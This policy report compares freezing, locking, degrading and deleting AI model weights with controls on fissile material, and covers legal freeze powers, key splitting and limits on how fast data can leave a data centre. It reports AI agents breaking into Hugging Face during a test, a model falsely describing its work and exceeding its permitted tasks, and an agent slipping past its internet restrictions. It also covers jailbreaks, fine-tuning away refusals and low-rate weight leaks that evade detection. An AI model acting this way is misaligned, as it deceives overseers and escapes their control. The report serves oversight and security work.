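# Freezing, locking away or degrading trained AI model weights, compared with controls on fissile material

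## What trained weights are, and four ways of putting them out of reach

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights determine what the model can do, and anyone who has the file and suitable computer chips can run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, warns that capable models could help terrorists engineer biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure. If a developer trains such a model, the developer or a government can forbid the use of the weights, lock them away, damage them so that the model loses its capability, or erase them. Governments have long had a seemingly similar problem with uranium and plutonium, which also remain dangerous as long as they exist in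 usable form. Proposals about AI are usually modelled on the controls that governments built for those materials.

### The file and what it takes to run it

A language model starts as a fixed scheme of multiplications and additions whose weights have random values. During training, the developer feeds in text in small pieces, and at each point the program predicts the next piece. It compares the prediction with the piece that actually follows and works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. It then moves each weight a small step in that direction by subtracting a step size multiplied by the slope of the error. Over trillions of pieces of text, these steps produce a model that can write code or answer questions about chemistry. Most of what the model has learned is spread across a great many weights, so there is no separate store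 of facts that an engineer could simply remove.

The weights stop changing when training ends. Running the finished model to get outputs, which is called inference, does not alter them.

Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume training after a hardware failure and compare versions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that training a leading model normally involves many instances of the weights on different hardware, as well as numerous checkpoints. So even a developer that has shared nothing has many files to deal with, some of them containing models nearly as capable as the final one.

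The best public figures for the size of these files come from open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The model card for one of the largest, *Kimi K3* from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a format that takes four bits, or half a byte, for each, which makes 1.4 terabytes (TB). The programmer Simon Willison found a total of 1.56 TB on the download site (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*); some parts of the model use a more precise format that takes more space. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, had 1 trillion weights and took up 958.52 gigabytes (Willison 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). In a year, the number of weights nearly tripled while the file grew by less than two thirds, because the developer stored each number more compactly. A file of 1.56 TB fits on one ordinary 2 TB drive and takes about three and a half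 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

To use a model, a person needs the weights, the code and the chips. The code is easy to get for an open-weight model. For example, vLLM, a free program for running language models, supported Kimi K3 from the day of its release.

Chips are harder to get. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI computation) to train, but can then run on a single cluster of only a few. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest way to run Kimi K3. The number depends mostly on memory, since the chips together have to hold the whole file. Even at the low end of Barnett's range, training takes more than a thousand times as many chips as running the model.

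Serving the model to the public takes more than eight chips. The deployment guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, recommends several machines for production traffic, and SemiAnalysis, a firm that measures the performance of AI hardware, lists Moonshot's own recommendation as 64 chips or more. A company with thousands of customers needs the larger set-up, but a small group that wants the model for one purpose of its own does not. People who study misuse worry most about such small groups. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models can even run on a personal device.

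The same model can also exist in files that differ in nearly every byte. On 14 August 2026, less than three weeks after Kimi K3 came out, the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) published its own version, with most of the weights converted to another four-bit format. NVIDIA ran both versions through six tests of reasoning, coding and other skills, and their scores differed by less than one percentage point on every test. A disk search for exact matches to Moonshot's files would miss NVIDIA's.

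### Freezing, locking, degrading and deletion

The four options can be compared using one model. The French company Mistral AI opened its largest model, Mistral Large 4, to customers as an online preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Suppose that between those dates, when only Mistral had the weights, the French government had judged the model too dangerous to leave in use. The government made no such judgment, although Mistral concedes that the model could make real cyberattacks easier.

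Freezing means forbidding anyone to run, change or copy the weights while leaving them intact, so it works only if people obey the order. Mistral would have had to close the online preview, and its customers would have lost the model the same day. The files would still have been on the company's disks, and an engineer with access or an intruder could have restarted the model in the time the chips take to load it (about 18 minutes for the much larger Kimi K3, in NVIDIA's set-up).

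Under locking, the weights also stay intact, but behind a technical barrier that only named parties can open, usually several together. Mistral, for example, might encrypt every copy and divide the key between itself, a ministry and an institute abroad. Neither an engineer nor the company's management could then run the model alone, but the three key holders together could restore it in full. Locking doesn't affect copies outside the barrier, so a checkpoint overlooked on a backup server would still run normally.

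Degrading means altering the weights so that the model loses capability, either in general or in one field. Mistral, for example, might train a model further until it could no longer find and exploit security holes. It would also have to overwrite the original weights, since otherwise it would still have the more capable model. Customers could keep using the degraded model for translation and ordinary office work, so a developer loses less business with this option than with the other three. However, a skilled user might be able to restore the lost ability with further training.

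Finally, deletion erases the stored weights so that nobody, including Mistral, can read that copy again. The company would still have its training code, data, staff and access to chips, so it could train a similar model if it were willing to pay for the training again.

Freezing is a rule for people, so a government can apply it to everyone in its jurisdiction, including holders it has not identified. The other options are operations on files, and each changes only the copy it is performed on.

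The four are easy to confuse with measures that developers already take or that governments debate. Pausing training prevents the next model from being made but leaves the current one running. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests alters the weights, as degrading does, but it changes the model's behaviour and leaves the underlying ability in place. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but someone who has the weights can modify that refusal behaviour directly. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning a model (training it a little further on new examples), merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance.

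A developer can also offer a model only through a monitored service. It keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send in requests, which the developer can filter and record. It can also cut off customers who abuse the model. Most companies sell their strongest models this way. This keeps the weights out of customers' reach but doesn't limit what the developer can do with them, and it works only as long as nobody else has the file.

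### Who holds the weights

What each option can achieve depends on how far the weights have already travelled, and three situations need separate treatment.

When only the developer holds the weights, a government has to deal with just one company, which should know where its checkpoints are. The government can order a freeze, supervise the locking or watch the deletion. The remaining difficulty is proving deletion to other states, which Barnett argues could find it infeasible to confirm that every copy is gone, even if the developer had erased them all.

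Control is harder when a few others also hold the weights, such as business partners, a cloud company that runs the model for its own customers, a government agency, or a thief. A government can extend its order to partners, who are known and under contract, but a thief is unidentified and has no contract. Barnett thinks the authorities might still be able to stop further spread at this stage, but that verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely hard.

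Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no list of who holds them. Klyman and Piliero (2024) conclude in *AI and the A-bomb* that very little can then prevent the model's widespread use, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the premise that developers lose control on publication. Access spreads quickly. On 27 July 2026, Willison counted seven providers selling access to Kimi K3 in the same post that announced the release of its weights. Moonshot, the model's developer, keeps some legal rights. Its licence requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement before using the weights commercially. Such terms matter to firms that a court can reach, but they do not stop anyone else from running the model.

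A model that only its developer holds can become public in a single day, as Mistral Large 4 did 23 days after its preview, and nobody has a dependable way to recall it. Publication by one company also limits what another can achieve by keeping its own weights private. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, an ability that one developer locks away this year may be available next year in another developer's downloadable model.

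### Fissile material

For weapons purposes, fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear bomb. In that reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that split more atoms. Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the kind that sustains the reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, today mostly by spinning uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges, which separate the two kinds by their tiny difference in weight. Below 20% uranium-235, the product is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most power reactors use fuel of about 3 to 5%. At 20% or above, it is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into it. A reprocessing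 plant must then chemically separate the plutonium from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. The basic principles of a simple weapon have been public for decades, but enrichment and reprocessing require large specialised plants, scarce equipment and usually years of work, much of which is difficult to hide. Most of the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the United States' wartime bomb programme, went into the factories that made the uranium and plutonium.

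The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, bases its checks on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, and neither is a physical minimum. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fill less than half a litre, but an inspector can still weigh it. For model weights, the corresponding amount is one complete copy, and a second copy doesn't let its owner do more unless they also have more chips.

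Each of the four options has a rough counterpart in the handling of fissile material.

| Action on weights | Nuclear counterpart | What remains of the nuclear material |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Freezing production for weapons | The whole existing stock, still usable |
| Locking | Sealing stores under inspection | The whole stock, behind a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it |
| Degrading | Downblending: diluting HEU with uranium of lower enrichment until it is LEU | A larger amount of uranium, unsuitable for a bomb unless someone enriches it again |
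| Deletion | Disposal, for instance by using plutonium as reactor fuel or burying it with other waste | Material that is costly and dangerous to recover |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. A production freeze stops new material from being made, so in that respect it is more like a pause in training than a ban on using existing weights. An inspector's seal reveals a break-in but does little to prevent one, while encryption is meant to prevent break-ins but may leave no trace if it fails.

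People compare model weights with fissile material because a bomb and an advanced AI model both depend on finite physical inputs that few actors control, as Klyman and Piliero explain. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare fissile material to AI chips and group the weights with sensitive information. The comparison between weights and fissile material is doubtful because weights can be copied, so someone who hands over a model's weights still has all of them, unlike a state that hands over 8 kg of plutonium.

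## Freezing: stopping use while leaving the weights intact

A freeze needs no special technology. Someone with authority orders engineers to stop the programs that run the model, and the files stay where they are. The best-documented cases of 2026 did not fully ban running, changing and copying the weights, and it matters a good deal which activities they left out.

### What an order can stop

An order to freeze a model may stop any of the following activities without stopping the others: offering the model to customers, running it internally (for instance to write software or to test the model), training the weights further to produce a new version, and copying the weights to another data centre or company.

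Closing the public service removes most of the risk that customers will get help with a cyberattack, but it doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while the developer's own staff are running it. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running them internally in a cybersecurity test, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, so closing ChatGPT to the public would not have prevented the break-in. If a ban on use still allows further training, the developer can also bring the same ability back in a model with a new name.

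### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, received a directive from the Commerce Department about its two newest models at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available to a smaller group of customers, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

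In a letter seen by Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that until further notice it must obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties (Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Dasgupta (2026), in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, notes that the legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, through which the department controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Lutnick cited the laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The regulations also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

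On its face, the directive restricted only foreigners. US citizens could go on using both models, and Anthropic could keep the files and have American staff run or further train them. But an online account doesn't reveal its owner's nationality, and many customers reach the models through company software that passes requests on automatically. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that evening and kept its other models running. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the shutdown the only way to be sure of complying.

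Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction, and his department declined to comment to Bloomberg, so the only detailed account is Anthropic's. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It had received only verbal evidence of the method, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were just as capable of this. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, the freeze denied foreign users very little, because they could get the same help from a competitor's model.

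Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to the procedure. It wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts, and it warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

Officials and company staff met the following Monday. In late June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited group (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The Commerce Department based its decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos (Cyber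 Security News, 2026). The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

During the same period, US officials were milder with OpenAI. They asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was voluntarily cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. In internal tests the model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission for without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

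OpenAI cancelled only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and still intended to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A base model is the set of weights produced by the first and largest stage of training, before the developer shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI planned to find the cause of the deceptive behaviour and then apply reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards the behaviour the developer wants. Finding the cause would normally involve running the faulty model many times.

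The decision was sensible for this fault. If the dishonesty came from the later stages of training, OpenAI could go back to the base model and repeat those stages differently. The same decision would do little about a model that could explain how to make a biological weapon, because much of the relevant information would probably already be in the base model.

OpenAI had separately halted training of its most powerful models the week before, after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and that pause was still in force. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. On 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company said the new model beat the strongest version of Anthropic's Fable, a line that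 had returned to the market in July, on a test of professional work. If OpenAI followed the plan it had described in September, GPT-6.2 was built from the same base weights as GPT-6.1.

### Legal powers to order a freeze

The European Union has had enforcement powers of this kind since August 2026. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that a company restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any commitments offered there binding.

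Withdrawal and recall apply to products on the market. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before release, so the Commission would have had nothing to withdraw with GPT-6.1 Astra. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a serious risk, and on a bold reading, that might cover a developer's internal use of a released model. For an open-weight model, a recall would bind only the company that published it.

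The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed in the US House of Representatives in July, goes further. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone build a weapon or evading its developer's control.

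The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse within 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be a crime. Under this bill, Anthropic would have been given reasons and an end date, neither of which it received in June.

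The drafters also considered renamed and altered models. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers any version made by changing the weights, including by compressing them or merging them with another model. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the frozen model's outputs. In the GPT-6.1 case, the Secretary would have had to name the base model as well, because a successor built from the same base is not a modified version of the frozen model.

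The bill has two larger gaps. First, an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not cover a stranger who had stolen or downloaded the weights. Second, the bill treats storing a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but the emergency power does not cover storage. The Secretary could make use conditional on better security, but would have no express power to have the file sealed or erased.

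Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026. Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the bill's supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers.

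A rival bill from the same week in July addresses whether a developer can stop its model quickly, which the FRONTIER Act leaves open. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the means to slow, suspend or shut down their models when the Homeland Security Department orders it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The department would also have to check that the company had obeyed, but it could not stop training. Florida's attorney general has asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

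| Measure | Public service | Internal use | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce directive, June 2026 | Barred for foreigners; Anthropic closed it to all | Barred for foreign employees | Open to American staff |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled before launch | No announced limit | Planned, from the same base model |
| EU AI Act, withdrawal or recall | Can stop it | Not covered | Not covered |
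| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Could stop it | Could stop it | Could stop it |

### North Korea's frozen plutonium

The closest nuclear precedent is the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994 and which lasted eight years. That spring, North Korea had unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. By most estimates they contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, more than three times the IAEA's significant quantity. Under the agreement, North Korea promised to shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant next to it and to stop building two larger reactors. In return it would receive fuel oil and, eventually, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material.

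The rods stayed in the country. They were corroding in their storage pond, which could have given North Korea a safety argument for reprocessing them, so American technicians helped pack them into sealed steel canisters. The IAEA put seals and cameras on the canisters and the idle plants, and kept inspectors at the site. Like a frozen model, the plutonium remained intact with its owner, who had promised not to use it.

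This freeze, too, was partial, because it covered only sites on the plutonium route to a bomb. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on the other route, uranium enrichment, and the oil deliveries then stopped. In late December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. They left on December 31.

North Korea restarted the reactor in February 2003 and claimed to have finished reprocessing the rods by the middle of that year. American scientists who visited in January 2004 found the pond empty. Going from broken seals to separated plutonium took about six months, and North Korea held its first nuclear test in October 2006. The inspectors saw the freeze end, so other governments knew from the first day and had months to try to stop North Korea, although they did not succeed.

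A frozen model offers no such interval. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 loads in minutes, and a developer that has kept its servers running can start using it again in little more time than that. Reopening a service to millions of customers takes longer, although Anthropic began doing it within a day of getting permission. A user who wants to do harm still needs time to plan and carry out an attack once the model is running, but outsiders may not notice that the freeze has ended.

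Even after the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea never recovered the plutonium production it had given up, which was roughly one bomb's worth a year from its small reactor. A pause in training has a similar lasting effect, because the developer loses months it would have spent making the next model. Freezing a finished model only postpones its use, and the delay becomes less useful as competitors catch up.

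### What a fingerprint of the file can prove

Inspectors who supervise a freeze need to identify the file that holds the weights. They can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the file's contents. One widely used method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash.

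At the start of the freeze, the inspector computes and records the hash of every weights file. For a 1.56 TB file, this takes about 26 minutes at one gigabyte per second. If the hash still matches a year later, nobody has trained that copy further, damaged it or swapped it for a weaker model. The developer can publish the hash, because it does not reveal the weights. To check remotely that the developer still has the file, the inspector can send a fresh random number and ask for the hash of the number and the file together. Only someone with access to the complete file can compute the right answer, and the inspector needs a reference copy to check it.

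None of this shows that the model is idle. Inference does not alter the weights, so the hash stays the same however often the model is used. A duplicate also has the same hash. The inspector could seal a disk in a vault and find a perfect match every month while an identical file ran on another machine. A converted version, like NVIDIA's of Kimi K3, would have a different hash.

The rods at Yongbyon were easier to check because inspectors could tell from the material itself whether anyone had used it. Extracting the plutonium meant opening the canisters, chopping up the rods and dissolving them in acid, which would have left no rods to count. A running reactor also gives off heat and changes the composition of its fuel. Because running a model does not change its weights, inspectors would have to watch the chips that might be running it, or have the file locked so that the developer could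 not restart the model alone.

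## Locking: keeping weights that no one can open alone

Locking makes the developer's file unreadable until other people agree to open it, so it depends less on the developer's obedience than a freeze does. The basic techniques have protected banking systems and the internet's address system for decades and work just as well on a file of weights, but running the model safely afterwards is much harder.

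### The five steps of a lock

In the Mistral example, the company, a French ministry and an institute abroad were to share control of Mistral Large 4. They would first encrypt the weights, using a program that draws a random 256-bit key and scrambles the weights with it into what looks like noise. The number of possible keys has 78 digits, so no computer could try them all. Mistral's engineers would then have to overwrite every unencrypted original, including the checkpoints.

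After encryption, the partners have to guard a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte or more of weights. But anyone who holds the whole key can open the file, so the second step is to split the key into shares, none of which can open the file alone. Third, the partners store the shares in different buildings under different managers. They should also keep them in different countries, since otherwise one court or government could seize them all.

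The fourth step is to agree on a rule for opening: how many shares it takes, who may ask, for what purpose, and how long the model may stay open. The mathematics enforces only the number of shares, so the share holders have to check the rest before they cooperate. Finally, they log each opening. If every entry contains a hash of the previous one and each holder keeps a copy of the log, nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

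ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, has run a similar system since 2010. Its most important signing key is kept in tamper-resistant hardware at two sites in the United States. Each site has seven outside volunteers from various countries, and at least three of them must attend before ICANN's staff can use the key. ICANN films these ceremonies and publishes the recordings. However, all signing with the key happens inside one small device, whereas a large model needs a terabyte or more of memory spread over several chips.

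### Splitting the key

Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, is a better way to split the key than cutting it in half. If the key were cut in half, each holder would know half of it, and losing either half would make the file permanently unreadable. Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point.

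Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line 7 + 4x. All arithmetic is modulo 13, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 13. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line's values are 11, 15 and 19, so the three holders receive 11, 2 and 6 respectively.

If the first two holders meet, they subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 11 = −9, which is 4 modulo 13. Going back one step from 11 gives the secret, 11 − 4 = 7. The first and third holders get 6 − 11 = −5, which is 8 modulo 13, over two steps, so the slope is again 4 and the secret is again 7. The second and third holders get a slope of 6 − 2 = 4, and going back two steps from 2 gives 2 − 8 = −6, which is 7 modulo 13.

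A holder working alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 13, but the secret could be 0 with a slope of 11, 1 with a slope of 10, and so on through all 13 possibilities. Since the slope was random, each secret remains equally likely, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

For a real key, the prime number 13 gives way to a prime p larger than any 256-bit number. To require k shares instead of two, the line becomes a curve:

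f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and holder i receives f(i). Any k points determine the curve, and therefore s, but k − 1 points leave every value of s possible.

The choice of threshold is political. If two of three shares are enough, Mistral and the ministry can open the file over the institute's objections. Requiring all three gives each holder a veto, but losing one share to a fire or bankruptcy then has the same effect as deleting the file. If three of five shares are required, the file can still be opened after any two are lost, and no two holders can open it together.

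Whoever creates the key, or puts it back together, could keep a copy. Cryptographers have developed methods that let the holders generate their shares and later decrypt together, without the whole key ever existing in one place. The decrypted weights still need separate protection.

### The weak moment

A chip running a large language model has to use unencrypted weights, because methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow. Since the weights must therefore be readable somewhere while the model runs, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI developers, calls for protection against physical tampering around the chip's computing cores and memory.

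Confidential computing exposes the weights only inside the processors. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with this key. Whoever controls the decryption key for the weights checks the signature and sends that key only if a genuine chip is running approved software. The weights stay encrypted as they move through the machine, until the chip decrypts them in a protected area that the machine's administrator can't read.

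Cloud companies already sell this protection, and it doesn't have to slow a model much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one machine with it on and off. On NVIDIA's B200 chips, the protection made a language model run 1 to 3% slower with careful configuration and 30 to 40% slower with standard software settings. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so an independent test would be welcome. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput on the older H100 chip. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) attributes the slowdown to encrypting and checking everything that passes between the main processor and the GPU.

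Security is the bigger worry. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, depends on a protected mode in the main processor, and that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. That exclusion may be tolerable for a customer who rents chips from a reputable cloud company, but it is a serious gap in a lock meant to bind the developer, who may own the building and can take the machines apart. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

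### Chips that encrypt what they train

In ordinary confidential computing, the customer controls the key and the technology keeps the cloud company out. Locking a model against its own developer would require an outside authority to control the key.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement of this kind called "model locking". A secure processor would sit between each AI chip and the rest of the machine and encrypt any weights leaving the chip. Researchers could still train and test the model on those chips, but no one could read the weights elsewhere until a regulator, a treaty body or several parties together released a key.

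Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that this would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. The authority would control where the model went, but the developer could still run it on the machines that trained it. Locking the developer out as well would require chips that run the model only with a current licence.

A more ambitious design would allow that. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, which would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks and encrypts everything going in or out. Only a set number of authorised parties, signing together, could change the device's rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a fuller version in which these parties could be states. If someone tried to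 open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

FlexHEG is a proposal, and much of it still has to be engineered. Secure enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for over 20 years, but AI chips give off far more heat, and the 2024 report left open whether a state could break the best enclosures. According to the 2025 version, early systems will probably rely heavily on locks, seals and cameras. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that these would be a weak substitute. Evidence of tampering is enough if the aim is only to verify what someone has done, but a device that has to prevent future use must disable itself before an intruder gets the keys.

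Al Ramiah and colleagues put model locking one to five years away, citing Scher and Thiergart. But Scher and Thiergart gave that range for a less demanding goal, keeping weights inside the data centre that trained them. They estimated two to six years for restrictions on nearly all the world's AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that even then, the full system would come mainly with new chips, and older ones would run for years with few or no guarantees. A developer could avoid the lock by training on those older chips.

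Other researchers try to make a copied file useless without the right hardware. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tied a model's operation to features of a particular chip, such as how many clock cycles its arithmetic takes. They aim to make unauthorised use inconvenient and accept that major changes to the model could defeat the lock. *LLA* (2025) proposes altering some weights and adding to the chip small circuits that compensate for the changes only when they hold the correct key. With a wrong key, the model still runs but performs badly. Such schemes would complement confidential computing, which secures the environment in which a model runs but not the model file, according to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025).

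### Limiting how fast data can leave

Because weights are large, another defence is to limit how much data can leave the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leave, nobody can have taken more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, one terabyte leaves in about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, and Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take about 144 days.

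Thiergart and colleagues build their standard around this idea. Computers with direct access to the most sensitive weights would sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, cut off from outside networks. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave the enclave, so the limit would hold even if an intruder took over the software undetected. Staff would use encrypted disks to move anything too big to send within that limit.

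The cap also applies to the model's answers. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 English words a second, which is enough for a research team but not for a public service with millions of users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial remedy, which is to compress the answers. Text compresses much better than weights do, so the defender can then set a lower cap. The strongest model might also send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user.

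A cap also has to take into account smaller versions of the model. If a compressed copy half the size would serve a thief nearly as well, the 93 days fall to about 46.

Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). That paper recommends also checking whether a server's answers are ones the model would have produced, since someone might hide data in them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested such a check, which can run after every response. It quickly caught the cruder attempts, but after 250 responses it had still missed some that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or piece of a word). At three hundredths of a bit per token, leaking Kimi K3's weights would take more than 400 trillion tokens. The paper warns, however, that small secrets could still leak at such low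 rates. A lock's 32-byte key is that small, so it should never be readable on a machine that answers requests.

### RAND's five levels

The level of protection needed depends on who wants the weights. The US research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels in a study based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources |
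|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

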